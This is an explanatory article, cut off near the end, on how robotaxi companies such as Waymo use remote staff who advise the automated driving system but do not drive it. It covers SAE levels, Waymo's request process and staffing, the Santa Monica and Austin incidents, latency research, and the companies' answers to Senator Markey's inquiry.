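# Remote operators who can advise a robotaxi but cannot drive it

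## How a driverless car gets help from a person elsewhere

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software on board, does the driving. Sometimes the ADS encounters a situation it cannot resolve, such as unannounced roadworks or an object in the lane that it cannot identify. It can then contact a person in a distant office over a wireless network. Some services let that person steer and brake the car from a desk, but most US services let them provide only information or advice while the ADS keeps driving.

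Engineers take most of their vocabulary for these arrangements from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard better known as J3016.

### What the ADS does on its own

The dynamic driving task is the standard's term for the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing the destination and time of the trip. An ADS can perform the whole task for a sustained period, whereas a driver-support feature such as adaptive cruise control performs only part of it.

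The ADS works in stages, which engineers shorten to "sense, plan, act". *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. Cameras and laser scanners feed a perception module, which works out where the car is and what surrounds it. A prediction module estimates where the surrounding objects will move next. The software then plans by picking an action, such as waiting or overtaking, finding a collision-free path for that action, and setting the speed along the path. A control module turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

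A fault early in the chain affects the later steps. If perception classifies a shadow as an obstacle, the planner will stop the car even though the planner is working correctly. A remote operator can therefore help at different steps, and the step determines whether the operator is advising the car or driving it.

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver does at least part of the dynamic driving task. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) does all of it, but a person must be ready to take over when the ADS requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over because the ADS also handles its own failures. It can do this only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. Level 5 has no such limits. SAE International's usual example of Level 4 is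 a local driverless taxi.

The level describes what the manufacturer intends the car to do. SAE International says no set of tests could conclusively verify it, so a passenger can learn from the label "Level 4" what the car should handle alone, but not how reliably it does so.

When something breaks, or when the car is about to leave its operational design domain, a Level 4 ADS must bring the car to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help. The ADS must reach this state itself because no person is assigned that job. A passenger may be asleep, and the wireless link to a remote operator can fail. Shi and colleagues list a safe stop after a lost connection among the onboard protections a car may need. SAE International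 classes a feature as Level 3 if it relies on a remote person to perform this fallback, even occasionally, but does not call it unsafe for that reason.

The standard allows a car to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path, which may leave it in a traffic lane. Its passengers are also no nearer their destination. Remote assistance helps the car continue the trip and often helps it clear the lane. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) describes remote assistance as guidance to a car whose circumstances have exceeded the design capabilities of its ADS, "without direct control of the vehicle".

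### Monitoring, assistance and driving

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) divides the work of remote operators into three kinds. In remote monitoring, a person watches data from the car and can intervene only in very limited ways, such as triggering an emergency stop. In remote assistance, the person helps when an event calls for it, and the automated driving system (ADS) remains responsible for the driving task. In remote driving, the person performs all or part of that task in real time.

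| Arrangement | Who plans | Who acts | What the remote operator can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | The ADS | The ADS | At most, a command to stop |
| Remote assistance | The ADS, with input from the remote assistant | The ADS | Information, permission or a suggested path |
| Remote driving | The remote driver, sometimes with a path proposed by the car | The remote driver | Steering, throttle and brake commands |

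Shi and colleagues propose a single test for distinguishing assistance from driving, based on where the operator's input enters the car's chain of "sense", "plan" and "act". If it enters at "sense" or "plan", the person is assisting. If it goes straight to the controllers or actuators, at "act", the person is driving. The type of equipment the operator uses does not matter. For example, a remote operator might turn a steering wheel to show that she would go around an object. If the software reads the movement only as information about the object, she is assisting.

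Under this test, a remote operator who sketches a path for the ADS to check and adjust is giving assistance. If the operator sets both the path and the speed and the car merely follows them, Majstorović and colleagues class this as remote driving, even though the car's own software still turns the wheels.

Sources differ on what counts as remote assistance. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, pointed out a difficulty in the standard. Recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, and the ADS is supposed to perform that whole task under remote assistance. Read strictly, this means a remote assistant could not tell the ADS what an object is. Yet in one of the standard's examples, an assistant identifies an empty bag on camera and instructs the car to proceed. Shi and colleagues resolve this by counting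 help at the "sense" link as assistance, which fits the example better than the strict reading.

Shi and colleagues include monitoring in the other two forms of remote operation rather than treating it as a separate one, because a person needs to know what to watch for. The British standards body, BSI (2023), defines remote driving to include watching the road from out of sight of the car, ready to make an immediate safety-critical intervention, even if the person never has to intervene.

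A remote assistant cannot take control of a stuck robotaxi, although news reports often say that one did. The ADS drives before, during and after the assistant's answer. SAE International discourages using the word "control" without qualification because it means different things in law, engineering and ordinary speech. It is clearer to ask who is performing the dynamic driving task. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which concerns United Nations rules on automated driving, likewise says that the ADS may need support with a tactical decision while it continues to perform the entire task.

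### A lorry in the lane

Suppose a robotaxi is on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A double-parked lorry blocks its lane. The ADS detects the lorry and stops behind it. The only way past is across the solid line into the oncoming lane, and the ADS will not cross that line on its own authority.

With remote monitoring alone, a person in the office can see the lorry on a screen but can only tell the car to stop, which it has already done. It waits until the lorry leaves or a member of staff drives out to move the car.

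With remote assistance, the ADS sends a request along with its camera images. The remote assistant sees a man carrying boxes from the back of the lorry, concludes that the lorry will be there for some time, and replies that the car may cross the line to pass. The ADS can do the rest without further help. It looks for oncoming traffic, chooses when to go, steers around the lorry and brakes if a pedestrian steps out from behind it. It can also decline to go. Shi and colleagues explain that German law divides the work in much the same way for Level 4 cars. When continuing would break a traffic rule, the car must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition and inform a human supervisor, who may release a manoeuvre or suggest another one. The car must still verify the manoeuvre and may refuse it if it would put someone at risk.

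With remote driving, the person in the office looks at similar images but has to judge the gap in the oncoming traffic herself, turn the wheel and press the pedal. Her commands travel over the network to the car's steering and brakes, so any latency (the delay before data arrives) directly affects the manoeuvre. A dropped connection could leave the car halfway across the line with no driver until its on-board protections stop it. Under remote assistance, an ADS that had already received its answer could finish the pass without the connection.

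Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, used nearly the same example in an interview with Brooke and Visnic, *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, 2021). She said that passing the obstacle by remote driving would make the car Level 3, and that passing it by remote assistance would make it Level 4. Bogdoll and colleagues rate the car lower, at Level 1 or 2, for as long as it needs a remote driver. The standard is less strict than either of these views. It describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and then returns to its yard under a remote driver. On that reading, a car can be driven remotely and still be Level 4, provided it can reach a safe stop without the remote driver.

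### What help on request depends on

A remote assistant usually gets involved only after the automated driving system (ADS) has sent a request. For the help to work, the ADS must detect that it needs help, a person must be free to answer, and the answer must be right and still fit the situation when the car acts on it.

At Level 4, the ADS must detect when it needs help, because no human is required to supervise it. Bogdoll and colleagues note that many systems can recognise when they are unsure how to proceed. But a system can also misread a scene without detecting any uncertainty. If the ADS classified the double-parked lorry as a vehicle waiting at a red light, it would queue behind it without asking for help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is quoted in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* as saying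 that remote assistance could become a safety problem in this way, when the car fails to call for help and is "driving confused without realizing it". Shi and colleagues allow a remote assistant who happens to be watching to step in unasked, but they do not require anyone to watch while the car remains within its operational design domain.

Bogdoll and colleagues observe that remote assistance has no real-time requirement, since the ADS is driving the whole time and can stop and wait until an assistant is available. Koopman concludes that frequent requests are a matter of cost and not of safety. That is persuasive for a single car at the kerb, but less so for a car waiting in a live traffic lane. It is weaker still if many cars send requests together, because a company that staffs its office for ordinary demand will then have a queue. The cars may each be in a minimal risk condition while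 the traffic behind them comes to a standstill.

The sources disagree most about how much the quality of the assistant's answer matters for safety. Koopman reads the AVSC guidance as saying that remote assistants carry no safety-critical functions, so that the vehicle "retains full responsibility for safe operation". On this view, a poor answer should cause a delay at worst, because the ADS checks every suggestion. Shi and colleagues agree that the ADS may verify, replan or override what the assistant sends. But they also describe a case where this protection weakens, in which an assistant tells the ADS that an area is drivable although the ADS has detected an object there. The answer may lead the ADS to ignore the object and move outside its operational design domain, where it can no longer avoid collisions reliably. They require continuous human monitoring in that situation. Their account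 is more convincing, because an assistant who can get the ADS to ignore a false detection can also get it to ignore a real object.

An answer can also go out of date. The remote assistant sees slightly old images, and the street keeps changing while she reads them and replies. The lorry driver may have climbed back into his cab and begun to pull out just as permission to pass arrives. The ADS should detect such a change if its sensors and software can interpret it, but that is less likely when it asked for help because it could not interpret the scene.

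## Waymo's remote assistance, from the request to the car's next move

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave its first detailed account of remote assistance in a blog post, *Fleet response* (2024). It described the current design in February 2026, in a second post, *Advice, not control* (2026), and in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) from Ryan McNamara, its head of operations. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All three are the company's own accounts, and they give a clearer picture of how Waymo intends the system to behave than of how often it behaves that way.

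### What sets off a request

In Waymo's 2024 example, cones stand in an unusual pattern at a construction site. The ADS detects the cones but cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm which lane is closed.

According to McNamara, the ADS sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently carry on alone. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as those to check whether the car is empty or clean. The car also sends an alert after a suspected collision so that a person can confirm that one occurred.

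Assistants do not watch the cars continuously. Markey had compared them to aircraft dispatchers, but McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. A Waymo assistant waits in a pool, answers one car's request and returns to the pool, and the next request will probably come from a different car. The software sends each request only to a free assistant certified for that type of task. This uses staff efficiently, but, as Koopman pointed out, no assistant is watching when a car needs help but does not request it.

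### While the car waits

McNamara says a request is answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time to send data both ways and for the assistant to review the scene and reply. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps trying to resolve the situation itself, because the scene may become clearer as the car gets closer, or a vehicle in the way may move. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

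If that is right, most requests are unnecessary, and people answer only the harder ones that remain. The number of requests would therefore be a poor measure of how often the cars need help, which is why McNamara calls the raw count immaterial. The number of answers that changed what a car did would be a much better measure. Markey also asked for that number, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

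Some requests keep the car stopped until an assistant answers. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), Waymo said that its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but that the ADS sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it may proceed. How long the car waits depends on how soon an assistant is free, and answers came more slowly than usual during San Francisco's power failure of December 2025.

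If the connection fails, McNamara says, the car can keep going until it finds an appropriate place to pull over.

### What the assistant sees and can answer

The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a three-dimensional graphic of what the ADS has detected around the car. Comparing the two can help the assistant work out why the ADS is unsure. For example, the video might show a line of cones bending to the left, while two of those cones are missing from the graphic. The assistant can also rewind the video, which would help if a worker had waved traffic into the other lane just before the request arrived.

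The simplest answers are confirmations, such as confirming that the car may cross a junction with dead traffic lights. Others are choices, such as which of two lanes is closed by cones. When the route past an obstacle is unclear, Waymo describes three ways an assistant can influence it, each stronger than the last. The assistant can mark a lane as closed and leave the ADS to work out what to do, ask the car to use a particular lane, or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for the car to consider.

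Each step up this scale moves more of the planning from the ADS to the person. An operator who marks a lane as closed gives the ADS a fact to plan with, while one who draws a path has done most of the planning. All of these actions still count as remote assistance under Shi and colleagues' test.

### How the ADS checks the answer

When an answer arrives, the ADS compares it with what the sensors currently detect. It can follow, postpone or reject the suggestion. McNamara says Waymo designs the ADS to refuse a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions, and tests this in every software release.

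His example comes from a 2024 Waymo video. An assistant had suggested a path, but the ADS detected a cyclist about to enter it, so the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed that it merge back onto the road, and it did. The assistant's first suggestion was reasonable except for its timing. The ADS may also stop the car despite the assistant's advice. The car can then resume by itself, or Waymo may have to send a roadside crew to retrieve it manually.

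This check ought to catch a cyclist in the path. The sensors detect a moving object, the software predicts where it will go, and the ADS can find the conflict with the proposed path without the assistant's help.

Errors about what a scene means are harder for the ADS to catch. If the assistant says that the cones close the left lane when they close the right one, both lanes may be free of obstacles for the next hundred metres. The ADS would detect nothing in the way, and because it needed help with the cones, it would have no confident interpretation to check the answer against. Waymo's claim that the ADS can reject advice is therefore much more convincing for advice that would cause a collision than for advice about traffic rules, lane closures and signals. Senator Edward J. Markey's office doubts the claim on similar grounds in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which cites a Waymo car that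 passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave a wrong answer.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and spent several days at one of its centres. McNamara reports that the auditors found Waymo's practices in line with the AVSC guidance and examined whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving. An audit of training and procedures can show that assistants do not steer the cars, but not how many of their wrong answers the ADS accepts. Waymo has not released a figure for that.

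Waymo's other safeguard is checking the assistants' work. It logs every interaction, and supervisors review samples. Waymo scores assistants on correctness and speed, which can conflict when a scene is confusing. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses the relevant certificate and must retrain before answering live requests again. All assistants recertify every six months.

### How many assistants for how many cars

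In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half worked in Arizona and Michigan. The rest worked in two cities in the Philippines and held local driving licences.

That works out to about 43 cars per assistant. Assistants answer requests from a shared pool, so nobody is in charge of 43 cars. The fleet also includes cars that are charging, being cleaned or repaired, or parked for lack of customers, and these are unlikely to need advice.

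Waymo also published weekly totals of over 400,000 trips and over four million miles, which measure the work better. Spread evenly over the 168 hours of a week, they come to the following:

| February 2026 | Whole service | Per assistant on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the fleet | about 3,000 | about 43 |
| Paid trips per hour | about 2,400 | about 34 |
| Miles driven per hour | about 24,000 | about 340 |

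If a robotaxi averages 15 to 20 mph, including stops at lights, it takes 1,200 to 1,600 moving cars to cover 24,000 miles in an hour. That is about half the fleet, or some 17 to 23 moving cars for each assistant. This estimate is rough because the speed is an assumption, and a Friday evening will be far busier than the average hour.

These figures set only a loose upper limit on how often the cars get help. An assistant who spent 30 seconds on each request and never paused could handle 120 requests an hour, or one for every three miles of driving. The true rate could be a small fraction of that with the same staffing. None of the seven companies that Markey questioned told his office how often its remote staff intervene.

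The fleet has grown since February. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* put it at over 3,800 cars in September 2026, and a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, put it at 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in December. Waymo does not appear to have updated the number of assistants. Dividing 4,000 cars by 70 assistants would give 57 cars per assistant, but the figure of 70 dates from February. Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo also does not disclose how many cars are in service at any one time.

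Seventy is the number of Waymo assistants on duty at a time, though Jalopnik also wrote that it was the total the company employs. Staffing 70 desks around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. McNamara says that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, so the company does not expect to add assistants in proportion to mileage. If he is right, a rising number of cars per assistant would not by itself mean that the assistants were overstretched.

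### The Event Response Team

The 70 include Waymo's Event Response Team (ERT), its most senior assistants, who are all in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect the data that regulators require and arrange towing. Much of this work involves dealing with people at the scene, and it can take far longer than answering a question about cones.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows this sort of work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and had nobody on board. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly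 between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, braked, struck her near its front right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

No remote assistant could have prevented this. At 17 mph a car covers about 25 feet every second, so it would have traveled about 50 feet before even a two-second response arrived. McNamara writes that requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. Any conclusions the NTSB reaches about the car's speed and braking will concern the ADS.

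The assistant became involved after the impact, calling 911 from an office in Novi, Michigan, and later giving the car directions to move to the kerb further up the street, where it stayed until the police arrived. The NTSB does not name the ERT, but the task and location fit Waymo's description of the team.

McNamara writes that Waymo designs the ADS to pull over once it detects a collision, whether or not a person confirms the collision. In Santa Monica the car stopped in its lane, then moved aside after an assistant gave it directions. That was probably better, because the girl had just walked to the kerb on the car's side of the street. An assistant watching the video could make sure she was out of the way before suggesting that the car move towards the kerb.

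### The Austin shooting

Five weeks later, in Austin, Texas, remote advice was not enough to clear the road. In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a passenger ordered a Waymo car near the scene of a mass shooting in the city's nightlife district. According to Waymo's explanation in The Dallas Express, the car detected that the road ahead was blocked and began a U-turn. An ambulance approached when the car was partway round, and the car stopped for it. Stopping for an ambulance is normally correct, but the car was sideways across the street, so it blocked the ambulance.

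Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what happened next from a bystander's video. A woman shouted at the car to move. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and used his phone to scan a QR code on the side of the car, which connected him to Waymo's staff. About 30 seconds later, he was in the driver's seat. With Waymo's help, he took nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes.

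The ambulance had already gone to find another route. A spokesperson for the local emergency medical service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the delay had no significant impact on patient care. *Austin 6th Street shooting*, from Fox 7 Austin, reported that five city council members wrote a letter calling it "unacceptable" that emergency personnel had to divert their attention to a car during an active response. Both statements can be true, because another street happened to be open that night and the delay did little harm.

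The ERT deals with police, and in Austin Waymo's staff helped the officer take over the car but did not move it themselves. Under Waymo's procedure, if the car had sent a request, an assistant could have proposed a path out of the half-finished turn, but the ADS would still have had to assess the path as safe. With an ambulance close behind and people in the street, the car might well have kept waiting. A human driver would probably have edged forward or mounted the kerb. Koopman told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through" new situations, and that machine learning performs worst in them.

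The fallback therefore depended on an officer who was present, free to help and familiar with the procedure. Austin trains its emergency crews for this, and Waymo says on its page for first responders that it has trained more than 35,000 of them in person, across over 150 agencies. In Dallas, however, where Waymo had begun operating the week before the shooting, officials told the Tribune that they were still working out their protocols. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars through this work. The description fits this case, because a police officer at a shooting scene did a task that a company employee would otherwise have had to travel there to do.

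There were other cases like the one in Austin. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to developers about what he called a disturbing trend of driverless cars interfering with police, ambulances and fire engines. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took Waymo to be his main target.

### A prompt to creep forward

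Waymo has one tool that comes close to moving a car remotely. McNamara describes it as a safeguard for the rare case when a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of the ERT can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at a fixed steering angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. In February 2026 he wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (Reuters, 2026) adds that only the ERT could move a stopped car this way.

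At 2 mph a car moves about three feet per second, slower than most people walk. The tool is meant to move a stopped car out of a fast lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind. The assistant cannot use the tool to join traffic or drive round an obstacle.

McNamara maintains that Waymo has nobody who can start driving a car remotely, and he presents the tool as a prompt to the ADS. Of all the steps in Waymo's procedure, this one comes closest to remote driving. The speed is always 2 mph and a fixed steering angle determines the path, so by Majstorović and colleagues' definition the assistant is driving the car, though not very far, if the car merely follows the prompt. If the ADS keeps checking the way ahead and can refuse to continue, the prompt is very detailed advice. Waymo treats the exact limits of its remote tools as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which description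 is correct.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, considers this the wrong argument. He says that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. His wording erases the difference between advising and driving, but he is right that the choice of label does not determine the risk. Remotely moving a car a short distance onto an empty shoulder at low speed may be safer than giving a wrong answer that sends it past a stopped school bus at normal speed, even though moving the car looks more like driving.

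The tool would not have helped in Austin, where the car was on a city street with no shoulder to creep onto. It is mainly for freeways, and Waymo halted its US freeway operations in November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

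## Why most US companies do not let remote staff drive

Seven companies answered Senator Markey's questions about remote staff in early 2026. Six (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) said their staff advise the ADS and do not drive. Only Tesla said its staff may drive a car remotely, at low speed and as a last resort.

On 3 February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked each company whether it ever let remote staff "tele-drive" a vehicle. Markey wrote that, in practice, the difference between operating a vehicle and giving its ADS specific directives "can be difficult to discern".

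Delay, lost connections, security, staffing and legal responsibility all count against remote driving. Waymo gives delay as its reason, and Aurora presents the absence of remote controls as a security benefit. Several companies explain how their vehicles cope with a lost connection, but they do not give this as the reason for ruling out remote driving. None of the six companies says it withholds control to save on staff or limit its liability. The staffing and liability explanations come from researchers or follow from the companies' own figures.

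### What the staff cannot do

Gerardo Interiano, senior vice president for government relations at the driverless lorry company Aurora, writes that Aurora designed its automated driving system so that nobody can operate the steering, brakes or accelerator remotely. He compares Aurora's remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers, for instance about an unusual road closure.

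May Mobility says in its letter that its assistants have "zero direct access" to the controls or to the drive-by-wire system, which carries electronic commands to the steering and brakes. They can suggest a driving choice, or approve one the car has proposed that falls outside its pre-approved behaviour. At Motional, the car stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. Motional says that its automated driving system "cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator".

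Zoox's assistants, called tacticians, can assess a scene or suggest a path, but they cannot drive the car. At Waymo, the closest thing to remote driving is the 2 mph prompt for reaching the shoulder. Nuro says its assistants "do not directly drive vehicles" and that its automated driving system is the only driver while the vehicle is in driverless mode. That wording leaves open whether the equipment would allow the assistants to drive.

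Building a robotaxi without a remote-driving channel is more secure than having a rule against using one, because an employee or intruder could ignore the rule but could not use a channel that does not exist. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own statements about which kind of limit applies.

### How far the car travels during the delay

McNamara writes that Waymo has never used remote driving because it is "far more sensitive to latency" than remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these figures from the six companies:

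| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | not published |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | not published | not published |

Waymo's data takes 250 ms to reach the Philippines. In that time a car travels about 7 metres at 65 mph and about 3 metres at 25 mph, so a remote driver would see the car that far behind its real position. She would then need time to react, and her command to brake would have to travel back to the car. The next table assumes that she reacts in one second and that the return trip also takes 250 ms.

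| Distance covered before the brakes respond | At 25 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| While the images reach her (0.25 s) | 3 m | 7 m |
| With the return trip added (0.5 s) | 6 m | 15 m |
| With her reaction time added (1.5 s) | 17 m | 44 m |

A driver in the car would also need about a second to react, so network delay accounts for only 6 of the 17 metres, or 15 of the 44. That can still be enough to cause a collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car doing 25 mph, and a driver on board brakes hard and stops just short of him. A remote driver with the same reaction time would start braking half a second later. On a dry road, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car would hit him at about 20 mph. With the latency of Waymo's US centres, it would hit him at about 15 mph.

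These calculations may understate the delay in remote driving, because McNamara defines latency as the time needed to transmit information between the car and the assistant. A remote driver also has to wait for the cameras to capture the scene, software to compress the video and a screen to display it. The car's machinery adds further delay. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), researchers drove a real car over a 5G network and found that the combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually low but could reach 750 ms. They considered their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph).

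### What happens when people drive with a delay

Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, tested how latency affects drivers. They had 28 people drive in a simulator with no added latency, with 150 ms, with 300 ms and with a latency that varied. The tasks included weaving between traffic cones, parking and following a double curve.

With a 150 ms delay, people drove about as well as with no delay. At 300 ms they drove clearly worse, especially among the cones, where each steering correction depended on seeing the result of the last one. Many still coped with 300 ms in simpler tasks and at low speed. Participants also lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on.

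Relying on this study, Markey's office wrote in its February letters that a latency of 300 ms "can reduce driving performance". In the final report, it wrote that this latency "can make remote driving dangerous". The study supports the first claim but not the second, because worse driving among cones in a simulator is a warning sign of danger on the road, not a measurement of it. In a talk the same year, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (2019), Neumeier himself took 300 ms as the tolerable limit.

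Neumeier subtracted 50 ms from that limit for the car's sensors and actuators, which left 250 ms for the network. This suggests that the 300 ms covers the whole loop, from the camera to the operator and back to the wheels. The companies' figures cover only one direction, so a fair comparison has to count both. May Mobility's usual latency would then be 200 to 280 ms, Waymo's 300 ms from its US centres and 500 ms from the Philippines, Motional's 380 ms and Nuro's 400 ms. Under Neumeier's 250 ms limit for the network, most of these links would be too slow for remote driving, including Waymo's from Michigan.

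*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a newer experiment, tested longer delays. Twenty-five people drove a simulated car past construction sites, a faulty railway crossing and pedestrians getting off a bus, with either 100 or 300 ms of added latency and varying video quality. With 300 ms, drivers changed steering direction more often, a sign that they were correcting themselves. They crashed at 2.3 times the rate with 100 ms, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.7 and 7.6. The experiment therefore cannot establish that the longer delay caused more crashes.

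The experiment also had no low-latency condition for comparison. Even with no latency added, the simulator took 413 ms to show drivers the result of turning the wheel, which is already beyond Neumeier's limit. Drivers therefore had a long delay in every condition, which may be why their average speed hardly changed. The experiment does suggest that good video can make up for some of the delay. With 300 ms added and the better video, drivers kept within 2 km/h of their speed in the best condition, but Trautmannsheimer and colleagues could not show the same with poor video.

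Researchers disagree about whether a variable delay is worse than a long one. Neumeier and colleagues found that variable delay did not consistently harm driving. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that remote drivers tolerate a small, stable delay better than a highly variable one. The second view fits better with how people steer, since a driver can learn to allow for a constant delay. If it is correct, mobile networks are less suitable for remote driving because their delays vary. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite one set of US measurements that averaged 82 ms and another that reached 358 ms.

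Remote driving is difficult for reasons besides delay. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a remote driver's actions forced a safety driver in the car to intervene. Problems were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience, who braked late for traffic signs or became impatient with other road users. Remote drivers also cannot feel the car move, so they have to judge its motion from a screen. Training evidently helps, but a company that used remote driving only for rare emergencies would give its staff little practice.

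### Why the same delay matters less for advice

A car that has stopped behind a row of cones covers no distance while it waits for advice. If an assistant in the Philippines tells it which lane is closed, the data spends half a second travelling in both directions, but the whole exchange lasts several seconds, most of which the assistant spends looking at the scene and deciding.

The ADS can also reject out-of-date advice, whereas a remotely driven car would depend on a remote driver who would notice new hazards late. Zoox argues in its letter that its tacticians do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision, and that the car would not act on stale guidance that conflicted with what it detected. Lower latency would not stop an assistant from misreading the scene and, for example, giving a wrong answer about a lane closure.

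Motional says that its exchanges typically happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly, but a Waymo car may send a request while it keeps driving. At 25 mph, a car covers more than 50 metres in five seconds. By the time the answer arrives, the car may have passed the place in question or be too close to it to change lanes comfortably. Here too, most of the delay is the assistant's thinking time.

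Markey's office concedes that no research or federal standard has established a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, but argues that milliseconds matter when a car "suddenly finds itself in a dangerous situation" and needs guidance. That would be true if the car depended on the guidance to avoid a crash, but all six companies say it does not.

### Lost connections, security and staffing

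A remotely driven car needs an on-board system that can bring it safely to a stop if the connection drops. Under remote assistance, that system is already driving. Interiano writes that the lorry should remain safe if a specialist fails to answer, because the automated driving system would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If the connection fails during an exchange, Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and stop. Nuro also programs its vehicles to reach a safe state.

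Markey's office draws the opposite conclusion, that a car which stops when it loses contact must rely on its assistants. Both accounts are partly right, since the car may need an assistant to get moving again, but the companies say it can stop without one. The office's stronger objection is that the companies assume the car can always find somewhere safe to stop by itself, and a car that is confused about the road layout may be confused about that too.

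Aurora defends the restriction on security grounds. Interiano writes that if the ADS accepts no remote steering or braking commands, outsiders cannot drive the lorry any more than Aurora's own staff can. Such a design should reduce a danger that Markey described in his February letters, that hostile actors might physically take over an assistance centre abroad and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". At a company whose staff can only advise, attackers could not steer a car into a crowd, but they could still send bad advice. They could tell cars that closed lanes were open, for example, which is the kind of error that an ADS is least able to catch.

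The companies therefore still have to protect the channel. May Mobility encrypts it and blocks expired or unauthorised commands. Waymo limits each assistant to the tools they are certified to use, and Zoox uses a private wireless network that only its own devices can join. Nuro declined to give Markey further details, partly because it said publishing them could create vulnerabilities.

No company cites staffing as a reason, so this argument rests on arithmetic. If a person had to drive or continuously supervise every moving car, Waymo would probably have needed well over 1,000 people on duty at once in February, instead of about 70.

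A realistic scheme for remote driving in a Level 4 service would use remote drivers only for cars that are stuck. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues say one advantage of remote operation is that one person can help several vehicles in turn. But a remote driver must stay with a car until it is clear of the obstruction, whereas an assistant can often answer one question and move on. As an illustration, suppose driving past a set of roadworks took two minutes and answering a question about them took 30 seconds. Remote driving would then need four times as much staff time for the same number of stuck cars. A service whose staff only give advice can also run short of people. Zoox says it will reduce the number of robotaxis available if its tacticians become too busy.

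### What Markey's office criticised

The inquiry's first complaint was that no company, including Waymo, would say how often its staff intervene. May Mobility called its rate confidential and added that publishing the numbers could mislead, because the rate changes constantly as the technology improves and companies measure it differently. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies".

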